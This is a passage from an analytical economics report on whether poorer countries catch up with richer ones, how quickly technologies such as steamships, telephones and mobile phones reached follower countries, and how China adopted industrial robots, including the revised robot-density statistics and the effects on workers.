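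Countries with human capital below the median for the year took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, while those above it took 28. This means the better-educated countries had about an 18% chance of leaving in any five-year period, and the others about 6%.

Imam and Temple do not claim that schooling caused the difference. Countries with more schooling also tend to have better management, banks and public administration, and measured human capital stands in for all of these. Some countries also started just below the boundary and needed little progress to cross it. When Imam and Temple adjusted for each country's exact starting productivity, the link between human capital and leaving the lowest group shrank by almost two-thirds, and when they also adjusted for income, it practically disappeared. But countries with more human capital still had faster TFP growth over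 the next five years, even after adjusting for starting productivity, income and capital.

They also split the data at 1995, when convergence was beginning on the other measures. The average time countries took to leave the lowest group rose from 38 years to 56, although the difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' findings if countries in the middle did most of the catching up. Kremer and colleagues likewise found stronger convergence when they left out the poorest quarter of countries.

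### Judging by the winners

Accounts of latecomer advantage usually feature Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But if we pick only countries that we already know succeeded, latecomers will seem to grow fast whether or not starting behind helps. Suppose 100 countries all start at 20% of the leader's income, and each decade a coin toss decides whether a country gains on the leader by 2% a year or falls behind by 2% a year. After fifty years, about three countries will have won every toss and reached 54% of the leader's income, even though starting behind gave them no advantage.

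In 1986, William Baumol reported strong convergence since 1870 among 16 industrial countries, all of which had become rich by the 1970s. Two years later, Bradford De Long instead chose countries by how well off they had been in 1870, which brought in Argentina, Chile and Portugal, and most of the convergence disappeared.

The newer studies include almost every country with usable data, which avoids the worst of this problem. Imam and Temple deliberately kept the successor states of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, because leaving them out would have biased the sample towards countries with stable histories. East Asia's success still affects the results. Patel and colleagues find significantly slower convergence when they leave out Asia, and faster convergence when they leave out sub-Saharan Africa. But Kremer and colleagues still find a trend towards convergence after dropping either the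 episodes of exceptionally fast growth or any single region.

Comparing only the countries that caught up is still useful for judging how fast catching up can be. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Patel and colleagues quote, observed that postwar Japan grew much faster than the countries that had caught up with Britain in the nineteenth century. South Korea then grew faster than Japan had, and China faster still. Each had more existing technology to adopt than the countries before it. This supports Gerschenkron's claim that more backward countries grow faster once they start catching up. Estimating how likely they are to start requires a sample that includes the countries that failed to catch up.

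### Since 2019

None of these estimates uses data from after 2019, and the record since then is worse. In January 2026 the World Bank (2026) reported that one in four developing economies was still poorer than in 2019. In June the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecast that developing economies other than China and India would lose nearly a decade of convergence. Their income per head relative to rich countries will not return to its pre-pandemic level until after 2028, according to a passage quoted in New Kerala (2026).

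Most poorer countries are forecast to do almost no catching up this year. Business Times' *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind* reports that the World Bank expects income per head in developing economies outside China and India to grow by 1.3% in 2026. The Bank expects advanced economies to grow by 1.5–1.8% a year, and because their populations are barely growing, their income per head should rise at a similar rate. According to BusinessDay, by 2027 rich countries should be back at the income per head forecast for them before the pandemic, while developing economies will be about 6% below their own forecast.

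Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that nearly one in two developing economies had failed to narrow the income gap since 2019, so slightly more than half have narrowed it. The World Bank blames the failures on a series of shocks, including the current energy crisis. Governments in developing countries also have record debts, and private investment is growing less than half as fast as it did in the 2010s.

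Kremer and colleagues wondered whether the convergence they found was temporary or a turning point. We can't tell from seven years that included a pandemic and an energy crisis, but it now looks more likely to have been temporary than it did when they wrote, at least outside China and India.

China and India have more than a third of the world's people, but the regressions give China the same weight as Lesotho, so they understate how much the average person in a poor country has gained. But Pande and Enevoldsen (2021) point out in *Growing Pains?* that inequality within countries rose while countries were converging, and that more of the world's poor now live in middle-income countries as a result.

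## How fast did earlier technologies reach follower countries?

New technologies have reached follower countries sooner and sooner over the past two centuries. Steamships arrived in the average country more than a century after their invention, and the internet after about six years. But poor countries still use most technologies much less intensively than rich ones do, and for much of that time the gap in use grew. This helps explain why incomes diverged even as the technologies reached nearly every country.

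### Measuring arrival and use

Statistics on a technology often begin some years after it arrived, so economists usually have to infer the adoption lag from later figures on its use, such as the number of telephone lines or the tonnes of steel made in a certain kind of furnace. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn showed that graphs of such figures have nearly the same shape in every country. On a logarithmic scale, use rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Shifting one country's curve sideways and up or down makes it look like another's.

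Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, put both moves to work. If a country's curve lies to the right of another's, the technology arrived later. If it lies lower, the country uses the technology less intensively. In simplified form, the curve is

ln(use) = b + c·t + d·ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The numbers c and d are the same in all countries for a given technology, while b and D differ from country to country. The full equation also adjusts for the size of the economy, for wages, and for trends that affect all technologies at once.

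The last term makes it possible to estimate D. It adds d/5 to annual growth in use five years after arrival and d/10 ten years after, so its contribution halves over those five years but hardly changes between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth years. If two countries have similar incomes and growth in telephone use is slowing sharply in only one of them, that country probably got telephones more recently. After several decades the term adds almost nothing to growth, so the curves run parallel and the vertical distance between them gives the difference in intensity.

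Comin and Mestieri measure the adoption lag, D, from the year a technology was invented, not from its first use at the frontier, so rich countries have lags too. They express intensity as a percentage of the average for 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan but not Spain or South Korea. This percentage measures productivity, not the number of machines. In their model, 1% more intensity goes with about 4.6% more output from the technology, so a country at 90% of the Western level produces about 62% as much with it, other things equal.

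### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The average lag was 42 years. The table gives their results for eight of the technologies, with the lags of a fast adopter (the 10th percentile) and a slow one (the 90th).

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Fast adopter | Slow adopter | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
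|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 | 180 | 75% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 12 | 114 | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 47% |

Adoption lags have become shorter and more similar across countries. Slow adopters got the telephone 88 years after fast ones, but the personal computer only six years after. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to arrive in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere, compared with about 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1983.

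In intensity of use, by contrast, non-Western countries were further behind the West on newer technologies. By the same kind of trend line, they used a technology invented in 1820 at 55% of the Western level, and one invented in 1983 at only about 24%. The line is a loose fit, since the date of invention explains only 11% of the variation. In the table, cars and telephones have lower intensity than computers, mobile phones or the internet, so the gap did not widen steadily. Because each row covers a different set of countries, only large differences between rows are informative.

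Comin and Mestieri give the average intensity of technology use as 47% of the Western level. That figure includes the Western countries, which average 100% by definition. Without them, the average is about 36%.

Allowing for the effect of income on demand hardly changes Comin and Mestieri's results. Their basic model assumes that when income rises by 1%, demand for each technology also rises by 1%. If people spend a larger share of their income on cars as they get richer, the model would wrongly attribute the effect of low income to low intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri therefore estimated how demand had responded to income in the United States, Britain and France, and found that it rose by 1.6% to 2% for each 1% rise in income. With these figures, the intensity of use in non-Western countries fell by 0.44% for each year later that a technology was invented, instead of 0.50%.

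### How much of the income gap this explains

In 1820 average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the gap widened by a factor of 3.9. To see how much of this the spread of technology could explain, they put their estimated adoption lags and intensities of use into a growth model in which the world's technological frontier starts advancing much faster in 1765, the year James Watt developed his steam engine. The simulated gap widened by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual figure.

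They then ran the simulation with one of the two differences frozen at its pre-industrial size.

- **Only adoption lags change.** By 1900 the income gap had widened by 16%, against 32% in the full simulation. Lags therefore account for half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity for the other half. By 2000, however, the gap was almost back to its 1820 size, because lags had shortened faster in poor countries.
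- **Only intensity changes.** By 2000 the income gap had widened by a factor of 3.5, more than in the full simulation.

In the model, the falling intensity of use accounts for all of the income divergence in the twentieth century, while shorter adoption lags limited it. Over the whole period since 1820, incomes would hardly have diverged if intensity of use had not diverged.

Comin and Mestieri did not use income figures to force this result, which counts in its favour. Under alternative assumptions, the gap widened by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3. But the simulation starts with too large a gap in 1820 (2.5 times) and then widens it too little. These errors partly cancel out, so the simulated gap for 2000 is very close to the true figure. The simulation also has Western countries growing at 0.8% a year between 1820 and 1913, when they actually grew at 1.2%.

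The 75% is also an accounting result, so it doesn't explain why poor countries used new technologies less. Comin and Mestieri leave that question open. They checked whether later inventions needed more capital and found no such pattern. Geography hasn't changed, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries, so neither easily explains a widening gap.

### Is the gap in use closing?

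In 2026, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published an update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), making 31 technologies in the same number of countries. They report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

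The first figure is about right, but the second doesn't match their own estimates. Their only technologies from after 2000 are 3G, with an average lag of seven years, and 4G, with an average lag of two. Fifteen years is closer to the average for all their technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

They also put the intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the advanced level, but as in the earlier study, that average includes the advanced economies. One of their regressions separates the two groups and puts developing economies at 44%. Even this is high, because they count every country outside the same 17 as developing, including Singapore and Spain.

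Their most hopeful finding is that, among technologies invented since 1990, intensity in developing economies rose by 1.2% for each later year of invention, whereas it fell by 0.29% per year among older ones. They estimate that developing economies use 2G at 110% of the level in advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. They call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which a country skips a technology and goes straight to its successor.

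The data for these three technologies are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear, because they count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues estimate mobile phones and the internet separately and find average intensities of only 43% and 44%. The apparent convergence may therefore show that governments and phone companies have built networks almost everywhere, but it is little evidence of how much people use them.

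### Missing countries and missing technologies

Average adoption lags leave out countries that never adopted a technology, because those countries have no adoption curve from which to estimate a lag. If six countries adopt a technology after 20 years and four never do, the average lag is still 20 years. Comin and Mestieri have usable estimates for only 23 countries on spindles and 16 on heart surgery.

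Leaving out countries that haven't yet adopted a technology also exaggerates the fall in lags over time. A technology from 1825 can show a lag of a century, but one from 1983 can't, because a country that will adopt it in 2050 isn't in the data yet. The bias is probably small for mobile phones and the internet, which have now reached practically every country, but it could be large for liver transplants.

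Even where countries did adopt a technology, the data are often too thin for a reliable estimate. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. Most of the estimates that Comin and Mestieri rejected as implausible came from countries whose records miss the early, curved part of the graph of a technology's use. Without that part, a late start can't be distinguished from low use. Only nine countries had data on all 25 technologies.

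The results also depend on which countries remain in the sample. Comin and Mestieri estimate the average intensity of fertilizer use at 38% of the Western level, based on 92 countries, while Fink and colleagues, who kept only 20, estimate it at 95%. For tractors, the two studies used almost the same number of countries but still got 30% and 57%. The average for a single technology is therefore much less reliable than the broad pattern.

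The results also depend on which technologies are studied. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with data from both rich and poor countries going back to the early years, and treated them as typical of everything invented in the period. All of them were successful, and none is a way of organizing work, such as the assembly line. When Fink and colleagues added their six newer technologies, the downward trend in intensity across the whole sample disappeared, and it returned only when they analyzed older inventions separately.

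Solar power's average lag is 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and even fast adopters took 39 years. Rich countries also had to wait for panels to become cheap, so a lag counted from invention includes the time a technology took to become practical as well as the time it took to spread.

### What the 80, 40 and 20 years mean

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, gives simpler figures and contrasts them with the rapid take-up of ChatGPT. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40, and the internet took 20. In a later chapter, the Bank describes the same figures as the lag between high-income and lower-income countries, and applies the 20-year lag to computers as well as the internet.

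These two measures differ, and one of the Bank's sources uses a third. *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (Brookings, 2020) gives the same three figures for the time between invention and "widespread use". Indermit Gill wrote this commentary before he became the Bank's chief economist. He warned that such lags are hard to measure precisely and offered the numbers as a rough rule, with the lag halving in each wave. Neither he nor the Bank says what share of people or firms must use a technology for its use to count as widespread. Gill's chart relies on Comin and Mestieri's estimates, which measure when a technology arrives.

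The numbers are best read as the time from invention to arrival in poorer countries. The trend line for non-Western countries gives 79 years for a technology invented in 1820, 41 years for one invented in 1882, when electric power began, and 16 years for one invented in 1973, the date given for the personal computer. The gap between Western and other countries is much smaller, at about 42, 18 and 4 years for the same three dates. The Bank's own internet figures are consistent with this, as developing countries had 3% of people online six years after rich countries did.

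### Why mobile phones jumped ahead

How long a technology takes to arrive depends more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28%. Some of the difference between technologies is due to age, since the sample runs from spindles to 4G. But telephones and mobile phones serve much the same purpose, and mobile phones arrived after 14 years on average, compared with 49 for telephones. In most places, people now use mobile phones far more than they ever used landlines.

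Mobile phones spread faster than landlines mainly because they cost less per user. A phone company has to run a wire to every landline customer, which is expensive where houses are far apart, and the cost is hard to recover where people are poor. A single mobile mast serves everyone within a few kilometres. Customers buy their own handsets, often second-hand, and prepay for calls in small amounts. Mobile networks still need a great deal of capital, and Comin and Mestieri class them with steel furnaces in this respect, but millions of users share the cost.

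Where the cost per user is still too high, a small change in price can greatly affect how many people adopt a technology. Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets in 2009, and purchases then rose by 200%, according to a study by Deloitte and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The operators had an interest in that conclusion, and handsets were getting cheaper anyway, so the tax cut can't explain the whole increase. Daniel Björkegren, an economist who studied the spread of phones in Rwanda, gives a better reason to avoid such taxes. A phone becomes more useful as more people have one, so a tax that keeps one person from buying also harms everyone who would have called them. The World Bank cites his work for the estimate that handset taxes cost society more than three times what they raise.

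The phone also solved a problem that people already had, as it did for the fishermen of Kerala. Mobile money is an even clearer example. In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets customers keep money in an account linked to their phone number and send it to someone else by phone. Shopkeepers act as agents who take in cash and pay it out. Many Kenyans working in cities needed to send money to relatives in the countryside, but few had bank accounts, so they usually carried the cash or gave it to a bus driver. Safaricom already had the network, and its customers already had phones that could run the service, so each new user cost little to add.

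M-Pesa did badly in South Africa, which is richer than Kenya and has better infrastructure. Far more South Africans already had bank accounts, and they could reach shops and cash machines more easily. Vodacom closed the service there in 2016. A technology can spread faster in a poorer country because the existing alternatives there are worse.

Most technologies in the table had no such advantages. Cars need roads, fuel and mechanics, and a car costs a poor family many years' income. Electricity, like the landline, needs a wire to every house, and poor households buy so little power that the connection may never pay for itself. Personal computers arrived quickly, but they cost more than phones and need a steady power supply and some training.

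Gill argued in the Brookings commentary that a country can skip a single-purpose technology, such as the landline, but not a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, because later inventions depend on it. Mobile phones support the claim about landlines and are only a partial exception to the claim about electricity. Many villagers without grid power have charged their phones from a solar panel, a car battery or a shop with a generator, which works because a basic phone uses so little electricity. A welding workshop or a cold store for fish needs far more, so a village still has to wait for the grid or build something close to it before it can run either.

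## How fast have follower economies absorbed industrial robots?

China had almost no industrial robots in 2000 and more than two million in 2024. No other large follower economy has come close. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, while India, Mexico and Brazil together installed about 20,000. But China has so many factory workers that it still has only about 60% as many robots per worker as the United States. Until April 2026, the standard statistics showed China well ahead of the United States on this measure.

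An industrial robot is a machine that a factory can reprogram for different jobs, typically an arm that welds, lifts, paints or assembles. Lathes and conveyor belts don't count, even if they need little labour. Most of the figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which surveys robot suppliers about their sales every year. It estimates the current stock by assuming that each robot lasts 12 years, so the total includes idle robots.

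### From 380 robots a year to 354,000

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Four decades later, Chinese firms were buying a few hundred robots a year. The table's figures up to 2016 come from *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019), and the later ones come from the IFR.

| Year | Robots installed in China | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 380 | 0.4% |
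| 2005 | 4,500 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 15,000 | 12% |
| 2016 | 87,000 | 30% |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | 354,000 | 59% |

China overtook Japan in 2016 as the country with the most robots in use, with about 340,000. According to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), the number passed one million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024. It doubled in those three years even though annual purchases hardly grew, because China was adding nearly 300,000 robots a year and few of the old ones were ready for scrap. In August 2025 Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, described new installations in China over the previous four years as "more or less sideways", quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll-out despite global decline*.

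Purchases then rose 20% in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Metal and machinery firms bought 44% more robots than the year before, and carmakers 38% more, Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports. The IFR expects growth of 5–10% a year until 2029.

China also learned to make robots. Gerschenkron noted that most nineteenth-century latecomers were slow to master machine tools, and China looked similar at first. Factories in China produced about 5,800 robots in 2012 and 131,000 in 2017, but local firms made only 29% of the 2017 total, and foreign companies made the rest. Chinese brands supplied 30% of the robots installed in China in 2020, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Their share rose to 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, then slipped to 55% in 2025.

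Chinese brands' share varies a lot by industry. In 2024 they supplied every robot that China's textile and clothing factories installed, about 90% of those in metal and machinery and 59% in electronics, but only 31% in car plants. Car plants bought many more robots in 2025, but that doesn't explain why the overall share slipped, because metalworking firms also bought more. If Chinese brands had kept their 2024 share of each industry, their overall share would have been about 58% in 2025, so foreign suppliers must have regained some share within industries.

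Liu (2025), in *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*, gives China's own figure for 2024 production as 556,000 industrial robots, nearly twice the IFR's figure for installations there. Exports account for some of the difference, and Chinese statisticians probably also use a broader definition of a robot. Output is therefore a poor guide to how many robots Chinese factories use.

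### Why China's robot density fell by two-thirds

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In November 2024, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* that China had overtaken Germany and Japan. China's density in 2023 was 470, the third highest in the world, compared with 429 in Germany and 419 in Japan. In April 2026, the IFR reported in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* that China's density in 2024 was 166, which ranked 22nd. China's figure fell because the IFR had changed its count of manufacturing employees, not because China had fewer robots.

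*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by the blogger ameliakmichael, had already pointed out that the density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers is based on too few workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million factory workers. This is close to the 35.8 million manufacturing employees that China's statistical yearbook gives for "urban non-private units". That category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies and rural firms, which now employ most factory workers. China's economic census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the robots by 105 million gives a density of 167.

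The IFR's new figure of 166 almost exactly matches the blogger's, but partly by coincidence. The blogger used the number of robots in 2023, and the IFR used the number in 2024, which was about 270,000 higher. A density of 166 with 2,027,000 robots implies about 122 million workers, close to the census total with the self-employed included.

The IFR also reported that China's density had grown by 17% in 2024, so the 2023 figure on the new basis must have been about 142 (166 / 1.17), not 470. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* reports that the newest release gives a density of 193 for 2025 and growth of 147% since 2020, so the density in 2020 was about 78.

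| Year | Old series | Revised series |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 78 |
| 2022 | 402 | – |
| 2023 | 470 | about 142 |
| 2024 | 567 | 166 |
| 2025 | – | 193 |

The figure of 567 comes from Caixin's *China's Robotics Revenue Soars as Industry Races to Crack Embodied AI* (2025) and again implies a workforce of only about 36 million. The two columns can't be joined into one series, because a chart running from 470 in 2023 to 166 in 2024 would show China's robots per worker falling by two-thirds in a year when it installed 295,000 robots.

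In the revised figures, China had 193 robots per 10,000 employees in 2025, against 323 in the United States. China now ranks 19th, a little ahead of Finland, which has 183 according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The revision overturns the common claim that China had overtaken Germany and Japan. It also overturns the claim that China passed the United States in 2021, which ITIF's *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023) reported, citing the IFR.

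Claims about larger regions are also unreliable, because China weighs so heavily in their averages. The IFR put Asia's average at 182 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees for 2023 and at 131 for 2024. It announced a record world average of 162 for 2023, then announced a lower figure, 152, as another record in November 2026.

The "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 called for 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, three times the density reported at the time. On the revised count, China was only about halfway to that target in 2020 and passed it in 2024. But the planners were presumably using the narrower count of workers, so it would be unfair to say they missed the target.

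The new figure may slightly understate China's robot density relative to America's, which seems to be based on 12.9 million payroll employees, excluding the self-employed. Excluding China's self-employed too would raise its 2024 density to roughly 190, still far below the American 307. Other countries' figures also change abruptly. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, which looks more like another revision than Korean firms scrapping a large part of their robots.

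Herrendorf and colleagues found the same kind of undercount behind Rodrik's figures on manufacturing productivity. For China, better numbers were available long before the IFR's correction. Cheng and colleagues estimated that China had 103 million manufacturing workers in 2016. With 340,000 robots, that gives a density of only about 33 robots per 10,000 workers.

The revised figures still show China's robot density rising from about 78 to 193 in five years, while American density has been growing by a few percent a year.

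### When a robot is cheaper than a worker

A firm that only wants to cut costs will buy a robot if it costs less per year than the workers it replaces. The hourly labour cost at which the two are equal is

w* = [P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) + m] / (n · H)

P is the installed price of the robot, r is the interest rate, and T is the number of years the robot lasts. The first term is the yearly payment on a loan that covers the price and is repaid over the robot's life. The yearly cost of maintenance, power and a technician's time is m. The robot replaces n workers, who each work H hours a year.

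Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a robot arm with its gripper, safety fence and programming costs $100,000, lasts ten years, costs $10,000 a year to run and does the work of one person per shift. H is 2,640 hours a year, because Chinese employees in the survey used in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) worked about 220 hours a month. The last three columns give w*, the labour cost above which buying the robot saves money.

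| Case | Yearly cost | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% interest | $22,950 | $8.69 | $4.35 | $2.90 |
| 10% interest | $26,275 | $9.95 | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| 5% interest, robot at half price | $16,475 | $6.24 | $3.12 | $2.08 |

Cheng and colleagues report that labour in Chinese manufacturing cost about $3.30 an hour in 2015. At that wage the robot pays for itself in a factory that runs three shifts a day, but not in one that runs two. Real wages there had been growing by 9.7% a year, and if that pace had continued, two shifts would have been enough by 2018. Halving the robot's price, through a subsidy or cheaper Chinese robots, makes two shifts enough straight away. Expensive credit holds followers back here too, because a firm that has to borrow at 10% would do slightly better to keep its workers even with three shifts.

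The city of Dongguan, in Guangdong province, offers a rough check on these numbers. From 2014 it paid firms to replace workers with machines. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied, with a total investment of over 10 billion yuan and 71,000 fewer jobs. That is about 140,000 yuan, or $21,000, for each job removed. At $3.30 an hour a worker cost about $8,700 a year, so the machines would have paid for themselves in under three years, before running costs. The real payback period was probably longer, because neither the firms, which wanted the subsidy, nor the city, which wanted the program to succeed, had much reason to understate the savings.

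The formula also leaves out quality. A robot puts every weld in the same place, and a company that sells cars or phones abroad may need that precision regardless of labor costs.

### Wages, ageing, industry mix and subsidies

In China, robot purchases took off as wages rose and the supply of workers grew more slowly. The working-age population grew by 17.7 million in 2003, its peak year for growth, then by less and less until it began to shrink in 2015. Many other things also rose in China over this period, so timing alone cannot show what drove the purchases.

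China's manufacturing employment rose from 62 million in 2005 to 103 million in 2016, as people moved from the countryside to city factories. Firms could still find workers, but they had to pay them more each year. The break-even calculation shows why rising wages alone could be enough to justify buying robots.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, so countries running short of them have more to gain from automating. Countries that are ageing faster do tend to have more robots, and South Korea, Germany and Japan fit this pattern well. In China, however, Giuntella and colleagues find that robots pushed people out of work, especially those over 45, whereas we would expect robots to fill vacant jobs if workers were scarce. Ageing may have made Chinese firms and officials keener to automate, but a shortage of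 workers doesn't seem to have been the main reason they did so up to 2016.

The goods a country makes matter at least as much. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists conditions that suit robots, such as repetitive tasks, large production volumes, a need for precision and enough money to invest. The car and electronics industries meet these conditions best. China has produced more cars than the United States and Japan combined since 2009, and it makes over 70% of the world's computers and electronics.

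In the mid-2010s, carmakers had 44.5% of China's manufacturing robots, and electronics firms had 24.7%. The world shares were almost the same, at 44.7% and 23.6%. So Chinese firms seem to have bought robots for the same jobs as firms elsewhere, and they bought more because they made more of the products. Since then robots have spread to more kinds of factory, including those in small industries. Carmakers accounted for only 22% of new installations in 2025, and in 2024 China installed 95% of the world's new textile and clothing robots.

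The Chinese government's role is the hardest to judge. The industry ministry published guidance on robots in 2013, "Made in China 2025" followed in 2015, and a five-year plan for the robot industry came in 2016. Local governments added their own money. Guangdong announced a $150 billion fund for automation and robotics in 2015, a sum so large that it must have included much ordinary factory investment. The current five-year plan, for 2026–2030, puts robots at the centre of China's industrial policy and AI plans, and lower levels of government must align thousands of regional and sectoral plans with it.

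The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits the national strategy for China's success, but her organisation represents robot makers, who benefit from such strategies. Cheng and colleagues found no systematic data on the cost of China's robotics subsidies. They thought the subsidies had drawn firms into the industry, though not necessarily efficiently. The number of Chinese companies with "robotics" in their names rose from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, and subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of four listed robot makers in 2016. Earlier work cited by Giuntella and colleagues found that innovation subsidies went preferentially to state-owned and politically connected firms.

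In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li studied listed companies and found little evidence that the Made in China 2025 plan had raised productivity, research spending or profits. The study covered all the industries in the plan, so robots could be an exception, and the effects may take longer to appear.

Subsidies probably sped up purchases that rising wages would have brought about a few years later, and they helped create a domestic robot industry. The earlier purchases are worth less than they appear, because a robot that pays for itself only with a subsidy adds to the national total while the public covers a loss. The domestic industry may matter more, because competition among Chinese makers lowers prices for every factory. The policy also went against China's comparative advantage less than the heavy industries Lin criticized did, since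 rising wages were moving the country towards automation anyway.

### What robots did to Chinese workers

The most careful study of workers is by Giuntella and colleagues. They used the China Family Panel Studies, a survey that Peking University runs every two years, to follow 7,098 people who were between 16 and 59 and had non-farm jobs in 2010. They compared what had happened to these people by 2016 in cities where robots were spreading fast and in cities where they were not.

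They had no count of robots by city, so they estimated each city's exposure from its industries:

exposure of city c in year t = Σ_s (share of c's workers in industry s in 2000) × (robots in s nationwide in year t / workers in s nationwide in 2000)

Suppose 10% of a city's workers made cars in 2000 and 5% made electronics. If there are now 20 robots for every 1,000 car workers nationwide and 4 for every 1,000 electronics workers, the city's exposure to robots is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2 robots per 1,000 workers. The shares are from 2000, before robots were common, so later job losses cannot affect them.

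A boom in Chinese car sales could lead carmakers both to buy robots and to hire people, which would hide any harm the robots did. Giuntella and colleagues therefore predicted each city's exposure from the average use of robots in the same industries in nine European countries. This captures the part of the increase in robot use that comes from robots getting better at an industry's tasks rather than from events in China. They also compared each person with themselves in earlier years, so fixed differences between people don't affect the results.

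A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure (a typical difference between cities and years) lowered a person's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. Most of the people left without jobs were looking for work, since unemployment rose by 4.3 points. Those who kept their jobs earned 7.8% less per hour and worked 8% more hours, so their yearly earnings hardly changed. Giuntella and colleagues think people worked longer to make up for lower pay and because they feared losing their jobs.

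The job losses fell mainly on people with little schooling. Employment dropped by 7.2 points among those with at most a middle-school education and by about half as much among high-school graduates. The effect on people with at least three years of college was not significant. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost 6.9 points and those aged 16 to 24 lost 3.7. Older workers tended to retire early, while younger ones were more likely to take technical training. Schooling helped Nelson and Phelps's farmers adopt new techniques, but here it mostly protected people from losing work to a new technique.

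The employment results look solid. They hold when Giuntella and colleagues leave out electronics, adjust for trade and foreign investment, or allow for regional trends. The researchers also found no sign that people were moving away from exposed cities. When they compared only the first and last years for people who stayed in the same city, employment fell by about 10 points. The pay results are weaker. They cover only 2010 to 2014, because a technical problem in the 2016 survey lost most of the income data, and the European figures predict Chinese exposure much less well in this smaller sample. In the comparison of first and last years, hourly pay fell by only 3.4%.

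This method compares cities, so it can't show whether robots reduced total employment in China. It misses any gain that all cities share, such as cheaper goods or new demand for exports. Factory employment in China grew over most of this period. Elsewhere, studies found large job losses in exposed areas of the United States, while Spanish firms that bought robots became more productive and added jobs. These results can both be true if firms with robots take business from firms without them. The period matters too, because the number of robots in Chinese factories grew about sixfold from 2016 to 2024. Wages have risen and the working-age population has shrunk since 2016, so the later robots may have done less harm.

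Official accounts were much more positive. Dongguan's deputy mayor said that more than three-quarters of the subsidised firms had kept or increased their workforces, though the same programme claimed 71,000 fewer jobs. Cheng and colleagues interviewed employers and workers and found little worry about robots. By 2026 the think tank MERICS described a debate within China about how AI-driven robots could affect employment.

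Some reports of job losses to robots are too large to be literally true. Giuntella and colleagues cite reports that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015, but all of China had only 340,000 robots in 2016. Even if every one had been in Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about six people. If the two million workers did lose their jobs, simpler machines must have replaced most of them.

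### India, Mexico, Brazil and Southeast Asia

Outside China, follower economies buy few robots. The table compares four of them with the largest markets among rich countries.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Density in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
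| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% | – |
| Mexico | just under 5,200 | −7% | 64 |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% | – |

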